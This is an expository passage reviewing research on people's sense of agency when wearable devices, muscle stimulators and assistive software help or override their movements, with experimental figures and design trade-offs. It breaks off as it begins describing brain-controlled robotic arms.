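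The psychologist Daniel Wegner explained such illusions by proposing that people infer their own agency, much as they infer the causes of other events. In his theory of apparent mental causation, the inference depends on three principles: the thought came shortly before the action (priority), the action matched the thought (consistency), and there was no other obvious cause (exclusivity).

Suppose a woman taps a smart ring to switch on a lamp, and it comes on. She feels that she switched it on because she thought of the light just before it came on, the result matched her thought, and she knows of no other cause. Even if the ring's battery was flat and a hidden motion sensor switched on the lamp, all three conditions still hold, so she will feel that she did it. A worn assistant could create the same illusion by predicting what its wearer wants and acting just after she thinks of it. On Wegner's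 theory, the assistant's actions should feel more like her own when it predicts more accurately and she notices it less.

Many researchers now combine the two explanations. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, set out a framework in which the brain draws on both internal signals about movement and external clues about the situation, an approach known as cue integration. The more reliable a cue is, the more it counts. Statisticians express reliability as precision, which is one divided by the variance, so a cue that fluctuates little has high precision. With two cues, the weighted average is:

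A = (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are how strongly each cue indicates "I did that", on a scale from 0 to 1, and p₁ and p₂ are their precisions. Suppose the feel of tapping the ring has a value of 0.9 and a precision of 4, while the woman's knowledge that the room has a motion sensor has a value of 0.3 and a precision of 1. The result is (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 5, or 0.78. If she puts on thick gloves and can barely feel the tap, the precision of the first cue might fall to 1. The result would then be (0.9 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.60, even though she made the same movement and the lamp responded in the same way.

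Cue integration is less well established than the formula makes it seem. The 2013 review *The experience of agency* described the experimental evidence for the approach as limited and preliminary, and left open whether the brain shifts the weights gradually or switches between cues at a threshold. The 2026 review *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* still presents cue integration as one theory alongside the comparator model and Wegner's theory.

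Help from a computer may affect a person's immediate feeling of agency differently from her later judgement of it. In Dutta's account of the comparator model, the feeling depends on whether sensations match the brain's predictions, while the judgement depends on whether the result matches the person's goal. On this account, software that achieves her goal by moving along a path she did not expect could weaken her feeling of agency without changing her judgement of agency.

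### Timing a tap and a beep

Questionnaire judgements of agency can be misleading. Wen and colleagues warn that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if their sense of agency was the same in all of them. Psychologists often try to capture the immediate feeling of agency by measuring something that participants would not connect with control.

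In 2002, Patrick Haggard and two colleagues found that people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are. If a button press causes a beep, people perceive the press as slightly later than it was and the beep as slightly earlier. This is called intentional binding, and researchers usually treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

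Coyle, Moore and colleagues, in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), used this effect to compare pressing a button on a keypad with tapping the skin. They taped a small contact microphone to each participant's left arm to detect taps from the right hand. Participants watched an on-screen clock whose single hand went round every 2,560 milliseconds. They pressed the button or tapped the arm whenever they liked, and a beep followed 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the clock hand had been when they acted or, in separate trials, when they heard the beep.

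People make errors in reading a moving clock, so the experimenters also measured these errors in trials where participants acted and no beep followed, and in trials where they heard a beep without acting. Each person completed 40 trials of each type with each device, or 320 in all.

The binding for the button works out as follows:

1. On average, participants placed a press that caused no beep 4.10 ms too early, and a press that caused one 2.71 ms too late. The press therefore shifted towards the beep by 6.81 ms.
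2. They placed a beep they had not caused 16.46 ms too late, and a beep they had caused 19.64 ms too early. The beep therefore shifted towards the press by 36.11 ms, allowing for rounding.
3. Adding the two shifts gives a total binding of 42.92 ms. Subtracting this from the real interval of 250 ms leaves a perceived interval of 207.08 ms.

With taps on the skin, the perceived time of the action shifted by 29.66 ms and that of the beep by 79.82 ms. Total binding was 109.47 ms, leaving a perceived interval of 140.53 ms. Participants varied widely, but 15 of the 18 whose data Coyle and colleagues analysed showed more binding with the skin than with the button. The button result was close to those of earlier neuroscience experiments, which suggests that the team carried out the procedure correctly.

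A tap and a button press feel different for reasons unrelated to skin. A button moves under the finger, and it may be unclear whether the press happens on the way down or at the bottom. To test whether this explained the result, Bergstrom-Lehtovirta, Coyle and colleagues (2018), in *I Really did That*, repeated the experiment with 24 people and added a laptop touchpad, which participants tapped without clicking. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) reports the full figures for the 21 people whose data were kept.

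| Experiment | Input | Total binding | Perceived length of the 250 ms interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and colleagues | Button | 42.92 ms | 207.08 ms |
| Coyle and colleagues | Skin | 109.47 ms | 140.53 ms |
| Bergstrom-Lehtovirta and colleagues | Button | 54.28 ms | 195.72 ms |
| Bergstrom-Lehtovirta and colleagues | Touchpad | 41.32 ms | 208.68 ms |
| Bergstrom-Lehtovirta and colleagues | Skin | 95.53 ms | 154.47 ms |

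The touchpad produced no more binding than the button, so tapping instead of pressing does not explain the difference. The effect of skin over button was smaller in the replication, at 0.55 standard deviations compared with 0.91, but still moderate. The replication was not fully independent, because Coyle was among its authors and supplied the original software. It also excluded three people whose timings suggested they had reported the wrong event. Still, few findings about worn interfaces have been replicated at all, and this one seems fairly solid for taps and beeps.

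It is harder to say what the extra binding means for control. Each tap or press was supposed to cause one beep after the same delay, so participants had essentially the same actual control over the beep with every device. The microphone may even have been slightly less dependable than the button, since in a later reaction-time test with similar equipment, Bergström and colleagues recorded missed or late responses in 7.86% of trials on the skin and 2.26% with the button. If binding measures the sense of agency, the experiments show that this sense can differ while actual control stays the same.

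### Why skin might be different

Limerick and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. Someone who taps her own arm may predict the sensation with less error. The arm also feels the tap, so her brain receives touch signals from two places. Or actions aimed at one's own body may produce more activity in the parts of the brain that control movement.

All three explanations concern what the finger touches, and none depends on wearing a device. Many wearers control their devices without touching their skin, by tapping an earbud, pressing the crown of a watch or speaking. Neither experiment compared a button strapped to the participant's arm with the same button on a table, which would test whether wearing the interface matters. If the worn button produced no more binding than the one on the table, the benefit would come from touching skin, and most wearable devices would not have it.

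A tap on the arm also produces both a touch that the arm feels and a beep from the computer. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* (Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agency over one's own body from agency over events outside it. The clock measured how closely people linked the tap to the beep, which is an outside event, but the tap also gave them immediate feedback from the body. Someone who says "lights off" to smart glasses gets no comparable touch on her arm.

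Even if the second source of touch makes the tap easier to time, that can't be the whole explanation for the tap's larger shift towards the beep. Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013), in *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, tested a proposal that binding arises because people use each event as a clue to when the other happened, and give more weight to the more reliable clue. Under this proposal, if the tap were easier to time, its perceived time should have shifted less than the button press's. In Coyle and colleagues' experiment it shifted more, by 29.66 ms compared with 6.81 ms for the button.

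### Does binding measure agency?

Haggard and his colleagues provided the original evidence that binding depends on intention. After a voluntary press, the interval before the beep seemed shorter than it was, but when a magnetic pulse to the brain made a participant's finger move involuntarily, the interval seemed longer. Moore describes a later experiment in which binding depended on prediction as well as on the outcome. When a beep was very likely to follow a press, people showed binding even in trials where it did not sound, but when a beep was unlikely, they showed binding only if it sounded.

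Critics argue that binding reflects a belief that one event caused another, whether or not anyone intended it. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) reports that binding disappeared in one study when participants came to believe that the two events had no causal connection. In *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency*, Legaspi and Toyoizumi (2019) built a mathematical model that produces binding for both intended and unintended actions, as long as the person has reliable sensations and high confidence that the action caused the outcome. Bergström and colleagues also cite two studies that found binding when participants watched someone else act.

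A person can cause something without controlling it. A man who knocks over a vase with his elbow causes it to break, but he did not control what happened. If binding tracks causality, a large value means that someone perceived her action and its effect as closely connected, but not necessarily that she felt she had chosen the effect or could have prevented it.

Binding also does not consistently match other measures of agency. According to Bergström and colleagues, a 2014 study by John Dewey and Günther Knoblich found no correlation between binding and people's own reports of agency. Dewey and Knoblich also found none between binding and sensory attenuation, in which sensations feel weaker when people produce them themselves, even though researchers use both as indirect measures of agency. Wen and colleagues cite studies for and against a link between binding and explicit reports, and suggest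 that the two may reflect different processes.

Binding is still useful, because it is difficult to fake and the skin result has held up twice. But it is better evidence of a perceived connection between an action and its effect than of control in any fuller sense. It is also impractical for most worn AI, because the clock method can take more than 20 minutes for each condition, requires constant attention and works best with effects that follow within a second. It would not work during a job interview, where the wearer of an in-ear assistant has to talk and listen.

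### Asking people after a game

To test whether the difference in binding matters in a more ordinary task, Bergström and colleagues had 42 people play a simple video game. Players fired at passing UFOs by pressing a button, tapping a touchpad or tapping their own arm. They had one shot at each UFO and played for three minutes with each method. After each round, they answered questions about control, effort, ease of use and whether the device felt like part of their body.

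Players reported more control with the skin than with the touchpad on all three questions about control, in line with the binding results. But their ratings of the skin and the button did not differ significantly on two of the questions, and they rated the button higher on the third, which was about how much control they felt.

Players may have reported more control with the button because they performed better with it. They hit 95.92% of the UFOs with the button, compared with 92.19% using the skin and 92.06% using the touchpad. They missed about three more UFOs per game with the skin than with the button. This difference is small, but players could see each miss, and the screen displayed their hit rate. Across the devices, players who hit more targets tended to report more control, although the correlation was weak. Bergström and colleagues conclude that good performance may mask the effect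 of a stronger immediate feeling of control.

The 42 players did not do the clock task, so nobody knows whether those who reported more control would also have shown more binding. Bergström and colleagues relied on average differences from the earlier experiments and acknowledge that they could not compare the two measures person by person.

On a scale from 0 to 1, players rated ownership, the feeling that the interface was part of their body, at 0.816 for the skin and 0.415 for the button. Their answers about control showed no comparable advantage for the skin. An interface on the skin may therefore feel much more like part of a person without making her feel any more in control than a button does.

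### A robotic arm on and off the shoulder

A more direct way to study the effect of wearing a device is to compare it on and off the body while keeping everything else the same. *MESSPa* (Vimolmongkolporn, Gourmelen and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this with a robotic arm that people could wear on a shoulder harness or operate from a distance. Participants aimed the arm's laser pointer at printed circles for five minutes at a time, sometimes while calling out the colour of a circle on a screen.

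Thirteen people controlled the arm with a shoulder pad. A tracker on the pad copied their upper-body movements directly to the robot, and four small balloons pressed on the shoulder to show which quarter of its workspace the arm was in. Twelve people in an earlier study by the same laboratory had used a keyboard instead. Both groups operated the arm both on the shoulder and off it.

Taking the arm off the shoulder slowed keyboard users by an average of 2.1 seconds per target and pad users by 0.6 seconds. With the colour task added, the differences were 1.8 and 0.3 seconds. Detachment may not be the only cause, because removing the arm also changed the distance and angle from which participants saw the targets. Vimolmongkolporn and colleagues point out that the view changed in the same way for both groups, so if the view alone caused the delays, they should have been similar. This argument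 is reasonable but not decisive, because an awkward view might cause more difficulty for someone who has to translate it into key presses than for someone who moves with the arm. The researchers plan to test a detached arm placed right beside the shoulder, which would separate the effect of contact from that of viewpoint.

Vimolmongkolporn and colleagues report felt agency scores only for the detached arm, so their results do not show whether people feel more in control of an arm they are wearing. The pad group scored higher than the keyboard group on agency and about the same on ownership. The pad stayed on the body, so this is some evidence that a worn interface can make a distant device feel more controllable. But unlike the keyboard, the pad copied movement and added touch, and the experiment can't show which of these helped.

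The questionnaire may also have measured something other than control. One statement that raised the agency score was that the robot's movements seemed to influence the participant's own, but a participant could agree with this because she was following the arm instead of directing it. People's sense of control also did not fully match their performance. When their only task was pointing at targets, people using the pad with the detached arm were faster than keyboard users but less accurate, by a few millimetres at most.

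### When the computer helps with an external tool

In the experiments on skin and in the robotic arm study, a machine carried out a person's command without interpreting it. A second experiment by Coyle and colleagues, using an ordinary mouse, tested what happens when the machine also helps with the action. Participants chose which of two green targets to hit, one on the left of the screen and one on the right. Software pulled the cursor towards the nearer target as if by gravity. The four levels of help ranged from none to a level at which the cursor would continue to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

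Hitting a target produced a beep after a delay, and participants estimated how long the delay had been. This is a quicker but less reliable way to measure binding than the clock. Shorter estimates suggest a stronger sense of agency. On average, the 24 people whose data the team analysed erred by the following amounts:

| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.78 ms |
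| Mild | −16.32 ms |
| Medium | 9.93 ms |
| High | 4.53 ms |

Mild help made almost no difference, though participants' comments indicated they had noticed it. Medium help lengthened the estimates by about 26 ms. High help did not lengthen them further, so the sense of agency appeared to drop at a threshold and then level off. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) suggests there may be a "sweet spot" at which a computer can help without weakening the sense of agency.

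The evidence for a precise threshold is thin. The overall difference between the four levels only just reached statistical significance, and individual results varied by far more than 26 ms. Coyle called for further replication. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that substantial help can weaken the immediate feeling of control even when the computer correctly identifies what a person wants. Participants still chose the target, and the software hardly ever misread their choice, but they had less influence over how the cursor got there.

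Bruno Berberian and his colleagues reported a similar effect in 2012 using a flight simulator, as Limerick and colleagues describe. Participants monitored a flight until another aircraft came into conflict with it, then chose a response and entered it with buttons. They then saw and heard whether it had worked. The computer took over more of the task at each level of automation, until participants only watched. The more the computer did, the longer the interval seemed between the button press and the sound. Participants had less to control as automation increased, so their feeling of control and their actual control fell together.

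Neither experiment used a worn device. A mouse on a desk can produce a strong or weak sense of agency, depending on how the software responds. The same should apply to a worn device, including one that moves the wearer's muscles or completes a movement, although signals from her body might change how much help she can receive before her sense of agency weakens. None of these studies compared the same AI assistance on and off the body, so the difference in binding between skin and button can't show how a wearer would respond to that assistance.

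### Feeling more in control with less control

Success can compensate for a loss of direct control. Limerick and colleagues describe a study in which Devpriya Kumar and Narayanan Srinivasan varied how much influence people had over a cursor they moved with a joystick. Binding was weaker the more the computer had done, but only when people missed the target.

Wen, Yamashita and Asama found a more extreme case in 2015. Participants used the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The experimenters varied the delay before the dot responded, which made steering harder. In one condition the computer carried out every command, and in the other it ignored commands that would have taken the dot the wrong way. With this help, participants did better at the task and reported a stronger sense of agency, even though the computer had ignored a large share of their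 commands.

The comparator model would predict the opposite, because a key press that has no effect should produce a prediction error, and many such errors should weaken the feeling of control. Cue integration explains the result better. The delays made it hard to tell which press had changed the dot's direction, so the link between pressing and moving was an unreliable cue. The dot reaching the square was a clear cue, and participants seem to have given it more weight. They were also reporting judgements of control, which depend more on success than the immediate feeling does.

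This creates a problem for designers who treat the sense of agency as a goal. Wen and colleagues argue, with good reason, that an automated car should preserve the driver's sense of agency, because a driver who no longer feels in control may stop paying attention and rely too much on the automation. But if a designer can strengthen that feeling by silently discarding the driver's mistakes, she could become more confident while learning less about what the car will do when she turns the wheel.

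The dot task had a single correct outcome, which the participants also wanted, so the computer served their intentions by ignoring their mistakes. But if a participant had changed her mind and tried to steer away from the square, the computer would presumably have counted her commands as mistakes and ignored them.

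## What happens to control when a worn device moves the wearer's muscles?

In the experiment with the moving dot, the computer could ignore a key press but could not move the finger that made it. With electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), a stimulator on the forearm can make the wearer's finger tap a screen before she would have tapped it herself. If the timing is right, she may sincerely say that she did it. Experimenters can check whether she also controlled the tap by having her decide not to tap.

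### How a current moves a finger

To bend a finger, the brain sends a command down the spinal cord and along a nerve to a muscle in the forearm. In electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), electrodes above the muscle send a short pulse that makes it contract without a command from the brain, whether or not the person wants it to. The technique comes from rehabilitation medicine, where therapists use it to restore movement after injuries such as spinal cord damage.

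A stimulated contraction also starts sooner than a voluntary one. The nervous system normally starts with slow, weak muscle fibres, which allow fine control of force, and adds fast, strong ones as needed. A current activates both kinds at once. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the delay before a muscle produced force averaged 22.8 ms in voluntary contractions and 9.7 ms in stimulated ones.

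Under the comparator model, a movement the brain did not command should feel foreign, and it usually does. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) quote a user of an earlier EMS system who found it "so remarkable to see my hand moving without my intention". When another system made people shake a spray can, they tended to attribute the shaking to the can.

### A faster tap that can still feel voluntary

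Kasahara and colleagues looked for a way to speed people up without this loss. They reasoned that awareness of an intention takes around 200 ms to form. If a current moved someone's finger during that time, when she was about to move it anyway, she might feel that she had moved it herself.

In their first study, 12 people held a hand over a touchscreen and tapped with the ring finger as soon as a target appeared. Unaided, they took 267.3 ms on average. Each person then made 50 taps, each with a single pulse of current delivered at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. Vibrating motors on the arm helped mask the tingling from the current. After each tap, they rated their agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

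When the pulse came within 10 ms of the target's appearance, the finger landed after an average of 47.5 ms, far sooner than anyone could react. These taps had an average rating of 1.25. When the pulse came about 300 ms after the target, the average rating was 6.81, but the stimulation saved no time.

Kasahara and colleagues described what happens between these extremes with a logistic curve, which can be written as:

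A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g − t₀)))

Here A is felt agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and g is the gain, the number of milliseconds by which the tap comes earlier than it would at the person's usual reaction time. Felt agency falls to one half at a gain of t₀, and k sets how steeply it falls. Across all participants, t₀ was 77.6 ms and k was 0.017. The curve gives a felt agency of 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 ms and 0.20 for a gain of 160 ms.

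The researchers chose to make the wearer's touch 80 ms faster than normal, as an equal compromise between speed and agency. If someone normally takes 280 ms, and the touch comes 40 ms after the trigger, the stimulator must fire 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 ms after the target appears.

Any gain in speed reduces people's sense of agency, even at the timing Kasahara and colleagues call a "sweet spot". At a gain of 80 ms, felt agency is already halfway down the scale. Ratings also varied widely. Taps that gained up to 80 ms had a mean rating of 5.13 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.16. One participant, whose ratings switched sharply between high and low, was confident in every judgement, while another with a much flatter curve admitted to being unsure.

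Some of the confident judgements were wrong. One person said they had not noticed the stimulator moving them on taps rated 7, although the current had moved the finger first on many of those taps.

### The same tap with a different intention

The second study comes closer to a test of actual control. Another 12 people made taps under four conditions, ten times each:

- **Preemptive stimulation.** They tried to tap, and the pulse came 160 ms after the target.
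- **Stimulation alone.** They relaxed, and the same pulse moved the finger at the same moment.
- **Sham.** They tapped by themselves and felt a tingle too weak to move the finger.
- **Immediate stimulation.** They tried to tap, but the pulse came as soon as the target appeared, as in most earlier EMS devices.

People felt more agency with preemptive stimulation than with immediate stimulation, but less than in the sham condition, where the average agency rating was 6.4. When they relaxed and the current alone moved their muscles, the average was 1.1.

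Reaction times did not differ significantly between preemptive stimulation, when a person meant to tap, and stimulation alone, when she meant to stay still. Her intention strongly affected her sense of agency but had almost no effect on what her finger did. She therefore had very little actual control over those taps, even when she felt that she had made them.

The gain in speed may also have been smaller than in the first study. The second group took an average of 229 ms to react unaided. If the finger again landed about 40 ms after the trigger, or 200 ms after the target, the average gain was closer to 30 ms than 80 ms.

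### Looking for the right moment without asking

In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai et al. (2024) tried to find a good timing for the stimulation without relying on people's reports. They used intentional binding, the disputed measure based on how close together in time an action and its effect seem. It requires people to choose when to act, so a visual target could not trigger the stimulation. Instead, participants held down a switch, lifted their finger whenever they liked and pressed again. Lifting the finger set the timing of the stimulation.

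In the first of three experiments, with 48 people, a voluntary press seemed to occur 36 ms closer to the tone that followed it. The shift was 13 ms when the current caused the press and 15 ms when people felt only a tingle, but neither shift was statistically reliable. The tone seemed to come earlier in every condition, by 72 ms even after a tingle that caused nothing, so only the perceived time of the press distinguished voluntary from involuntary movement.

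Seventeen other people then received pulses at six delays between 0 and 100 ms after lifting the finger. Only the 20 ms delay both sped up the press significantly and reliably shifted its perceived time. This is weak evidence that 20 ms is the best timing. The shift averaged 23 ms at that delay, compared with 31 ms at a delay of 60 ms and 25 ms at 80 ms. The result at 20 ms passed the statistical test because people varied less, and their median rating of agency at that delay was only 4 out of 7.

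In the last experiment, ten men responded to a light. When the pulse came 20 ms after the finger lifted, they pressed faster than in a sham condition. Their agency ratings were not significantly lower, but ten people are too few to rule out a loss of agency. The ratings were also higher than for the same delay in the second experiment. Nagai et al. attribute this partly to a more predictable pulse and a task that rewarded speed.

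The change of trigger may matter more for control than the choice of 20 ms. This stimulator fires only after the wearer lifts her own finger, whereas a visual target appears regardless of what she wants.

### When the wearer and the device choose differently

Everyone in these studies knew in advance which movement to make, and Kasahara and colleagues removed any choice so that people could not justify a decision afterwards. In *Whose touch is this?*, Tajima, Nishida and colleagues reintroduced choice by adapting the Stroop test, in which the meaning of a word conflicts with the colour of its letters. An instruction such as "touch red text" appeared for 300 ms, followed by the word "blue" in red letters on one side of the screen and "red" in blue letters on the other. Participants answered with the left or right ring finger.

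The 15 people in the main experiment had first answered questions without stimulation, taking 516.4 ms on average and getting 77.1% right. In the main experiment, a stimulator could move either finger, towards the right answer or the wrong one, at seven delays from 100 to 600 ms. The first touch counted as the answer, and the screen then showed whether it was correct. Participants then rated their sense of agency.

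When the person and the stimulator touched opposite sides, the ratings were high if the person touched first and low if the stimulated finger did. Adjusting the delay had produced intermediate ratings in the simple tapping task, but it did not here. A wearer can tell when a device presses the wrong button while she is reaching for the right one.

When all the touches landed on one side, people's sense of agency rose gradually with the delay, as in Kasahara and colleagues' results. People also felt more agency over correct answers than over wrong ones at the same delay. Tajima and colleagues interpret this as outcome bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on something else.

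Part of the bias could also come from how the study classified trials. It counted every trial with touches on only one side as agreement between person and stimulator. But a participant who disagreed with the stimulator might have seen that her finger had already hit the wrong answer and not bothered to touch the other side. Her low rating would then have counted as a low rating for a shared mistake. This could have happened more often after wrong answers than after right ones, because unaided participants were right about three times in four.

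Under either explanation, if a wearer has seen that an answer is right before she is asked who gave it, designers can't treat her report as good evidence that she would have chosen that answer.

### Waiting for the muscle's own signal

Myo Action stimulates the wearer's muscle only after it becomes active, so it relies much less on predicting what the wearer will do than a stimulator that runs on a timer. Electrodes on the forearm use electromyography (EMG) to detect the electrical signal that a muscle produces before it moves. Other electrodes start to stimulate the same muscle about 0.29 ms after detection and continue for 40 ms.

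A worn device can speed up a movement that is already under way because the muscle's electrical signal comes tens of milliseconds before any measurable force, and because a current builds force faster than a voluntary command does. The wearer starts the contraction, and the stimulator speeds up the rest of it.

Tanaka and colleagues tested this with 12 people who pressed a force sensor when a green light came on. The participants took 198.6 ms on average without stimulation and 175.3 ms with it, about 23 ms faster. They then did a go/no-go task, pressing for a green light and holding still for a red one. For comparison, they also did this task with stimulation on a timer, adjusted to each person as in Preemptive Action. They rated how much they felt in control of their action on a scale from 1 to 7.

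| Measure in the go/no-go task | Triggered by the muscle | Triggered by a timer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agency rating, green light | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Mean agency rating, red light | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |
| Mean reaction time, green light | 242.2 ms | 231.8 ms |

Half the lights were red, so a score of 50.4% means the timed stimulator made people press on almost every one. Participants could rarely resist it. One said, "I tried not to move", and another stopped paying attention.

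When people using the muscle trigger decided not to press, usually no press happened. This is stronger evidence of actual control than the ratings are, because it shows that the outcome changed with the decision. But about one response in ten was wrong, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the device firing when the person did not mean to react. They also tested only simple finger movements in a laboratory, whereas someone cooking or carrying shopping tenses many muscles for many reasons.

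The speed advantage also shrank in the harder task. The muscle trigger saved about 16 ms compared with the 258.0 ms people had averaged in practice trials without stimulation, and some of that gain could have come from practice. The results show that the muscle trigger preserved much more of the feeling of control than the timer did. They don't show that it preserved all of it, because no one rated their agency in the go/no-go task without stimulation. Seven participants described collaborating with the device, and one attributed 40% of the action to it.

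### Triggers and pulses in the brain

In *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation* (2024), Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp, to time the stimulation. Their system stimulated the muscle when it detected a pattern that typically precedes a voluntary movement. According to Tanaka and colleagues, this preserved more of people's sense of agency, but the rates of false alarms and missed intentions reached about 30%. Gehrke and colleagues did not report reaction times, so it is unclear whether the system made anyone faster.

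If the system misses the wearer's intention to move, she still moves at her usual speed, but a false alarm moves her hand when she has not decided to move it.

In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) avoided forced movement. They held a magnetic coil over the part of the brain that controls movement and gave a single pulse as the target appeared. The pulse was too weak to move the hand or cause any sensation in it. It was meant to make the brain cells there easier to activate, so that the person's own command would take effect sooner.

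Twelve people felt more agency with the priming pulse than with muscle stimulation, and not significantly less than with a sham pulse to a different area of the brain. However, the main analysis found no significant difference in reaction time between the three conditions. A further analysis that allowed for variation between trials put the gain at about 8 ms. The task involved no decision, so the study did not test whether a person could choose to stay still, though they should be able to because the pulse cannot move the hand.

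This comparison makes it harder to treat any of the agency ratings as absolute. Muscle stimulation scored lower here than in the 2019 study, even though the experimenters had timed it to suit each person. The *Primed Action* paper suggests that people rate each condition relative to the others they experience. Preemptive stimulation would then have rated well in 2019 because the alternative was a pulse that fired absurdly early, and worse here because nothing forced the finger to move in the other two conditions.

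Training with stimulation may also have benefits that last after the device comes off. *Primed Action* describes a 2021 study in which Kasahara and others trained people with agency-preserving EMS and found that they reacted 8 ms faster afterwards without it. The gain is small, but without the stimulator the person can still decide not to move.

### Where a veto is still possible

The figures from Preemptive Action give a rough timeline for a single tap:

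1. **0 ms:** The target appears.
2. **160 ms:** The timer triggers the stimulator.
3. **About 200 ms:** The finger reaches the screen.
4. **About 280 ms:** The finger would have reached the screen without help.

A wearer who waits until she feels the pulse has at most 40 ms to stop the tap, but participants in the Myo Action study needed about 200 ms to respond to a light, even when they were ready for it. If she decides earlier not to tap, say at 100 ms, her brain may never send the command, but the timer will still trigger the pulse 60 ms later.

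Even without a stimulator, people can cancel a movement only up to a certain moment. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues studied this limit in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016). Participants tried to earn points by pressing a button while a brain-computer interface monitored their brain activity for the readiness potential, a slow signal that builds up before a spontaneous movement. When the interface detected one, it showed a stop signal. People could still cancel after the readiness potential had begun, provided the stop signal came more than about 200 ms before the movement started. If it came later, they began to move even though they had seen it.

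Those 200 ms include the time it takes to see the signal and respond to it, and the participants were choosing their own moment to move. The limit may therefore differ for someone who changes her mind unprompted or is reacting to a target. Still, it suggests that a quick reaction leaves little time to stop. If an unaided finger lands at 280 ms, it must have started moving before then, so a separate stop signal would have to arrive within about 80 ms of the target. A red light in a go/no-go task is easier to obey because it appears instead of the signal to move, before the person has begun to respond.

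How much of this natural veto survives depends on what sets off the stimulation:

| System | Trigger | If the wearer decides not to move |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive Action | A timer that starts with the target | The finger moves anyway |
| EEG-triggered stimulation | A brain pattern that usually precedes movement | The stimulator may fire while she could still have cancelled |
| Nagai et al.'s switch | The wearer lifting her finger | Nothing happens if she decides before lifting; the finger presses if she decides just after |
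| Myo Action | Electrical activity in the muscle | Nothing happens, apart from false detections |
| Primed Action | The target, with a pulse too weak to cause movement | Nothing should happen, but nobody has tested it |

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues' results suggest a problem with using a brain signal as the trigger, even though it may be the trigger closest to the person's intention. If people can cancel a movement after the signal has begun, a device that acts on the signal immediately can turn a movement they were only preparing into one they cannot stop. Better detection would reduce false alarms but would not solve this problem, because the person really would be preparing to move.

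By the time the muscle signal appears, the wearer can usually no longer cancel the movement. A stimulator triggered by this signal therefore takes away little of her ability to cancel, but for the same reason it can't save her much time. It may still take away some control, because people sometimes start to respond to the wrong cue and then stop themselves, leaving a brief burst of muscle activity but no press. Myo Action could turn that burst into a full press. People can also soften or redirect a movement after it starts, and 40 ms of forced contraction would interfere with that.

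In all the systems that force a movement, saving more time therefore leaves the wearer less chance to veto it. The device has to act earlier, when she is less committed to moving and the software has less evidence of what she wants. A boxer or a competitive gamer might accept this for a movement she has practised thousands of times. Acting early is much harder to justify when the wearer has to choose whether to move.

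### Four dimensions of bodily control

In *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) offer a broader way to compare such devices. Their paper came out of a five-day workshop with 24 specialists, so it reflects expert judgement and discussion, not an experiment. They treat control as shifting between body and computer during use, and describe it along four dimensions: agency, directness, initiation and transparency. Preemptive Action and Myo Action use the same kind of current on much the same muscles, but they differ on most of these dimensions.

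**Agency** is the degree to which the user has control or perceives that she has it. For Myo Action, the two roughly agree, since people felt in control and their decisions usually determined what happened. For Preemptive Action, they can differ completely, because the finger taps at the same moment whether or not the wearer intends it, but she may still rate her sense of control a 7. A single agency score would hide this difference, so designers should record felt and actual control separately.

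**Directness** concerns whether control is implicit or explicit. Both devices control the muscle explicitly, by making it contract. This dimension therefore does not separate them from each other, though it would separate them from an earbud that only suggests a movement.

**Initiation** concerns who or what starts a change in control. A timer starts it in Preemptive Action, while in Myo Action the wearer's muscle starts it after she has switched on detection with a touch button. Mueller and colleagues give a contentious example in which a user asks a system that controls her legs to help her walk, but the system judges that she should walk by herself because she is overweight. Waiting for a signal from the wearer would not settle that dispute, because she has already given one and the software has overridden it.

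**Transparency** is whether the control is visible to the user. Kasahara and colleagues used a single very short pulse partly because people notice short pulses less. Two of their first 12 participants did not realize that the timing varied. A wearer of Myo Action would notice if her finger pressed when she meant to keep it still, but when the device correctly speeds up a press, she may not know how much of the movement was hers.

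Making a device's actions noticeable can weaken the wearer's sense of agency. In the 2019 study, even the sham tingle seems to have reduced some people's sense of agency, though it caused no movement. A designer who wants high agency ratings therefore has a reason to make the stimulation hard to notice, but a wearer who cannot notice it will find it harder to learn when the device acts and when it makes mistakes. A small light that came on with every pulse could inform the wearer without adding to the tingling, though none of these studies tried one.

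## Who is in control when AI completes a movement that the user intends?

A muscle stimulator speeds up a movement that its wearer could have made anyway. By contrast, when someone who is paralysed or has lost a hand wants a particular cup, the signals that a device can record from her brain or forearm are usually too poor to steer a robotic hand to it. Software can make up for this by estimating which cup she wants and completing the reach.

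When AI completes a user's reach for a cup, she controls less of the movement but may get the cup far more often. In one experiment, a paralysed man lifted the correct one of two blocks in 92% of attempts with this kind of help and in 46% without it. The help gave him more control over whether he lifted the right block, but less over the path of the hand.

### From a brain signal to a grasp

The man was one of two people with tetraplegia, or paralysis of the arms and legs, whom Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, studied. Both had electrodes in the brain and used them to control a robotic arm about a metre away. The system repeated five steps many times a second:

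1. **Record.** The electrodes detect the firing of nearby brain cells, and software converts the firing rates into a command to move the hand and to open or close it.
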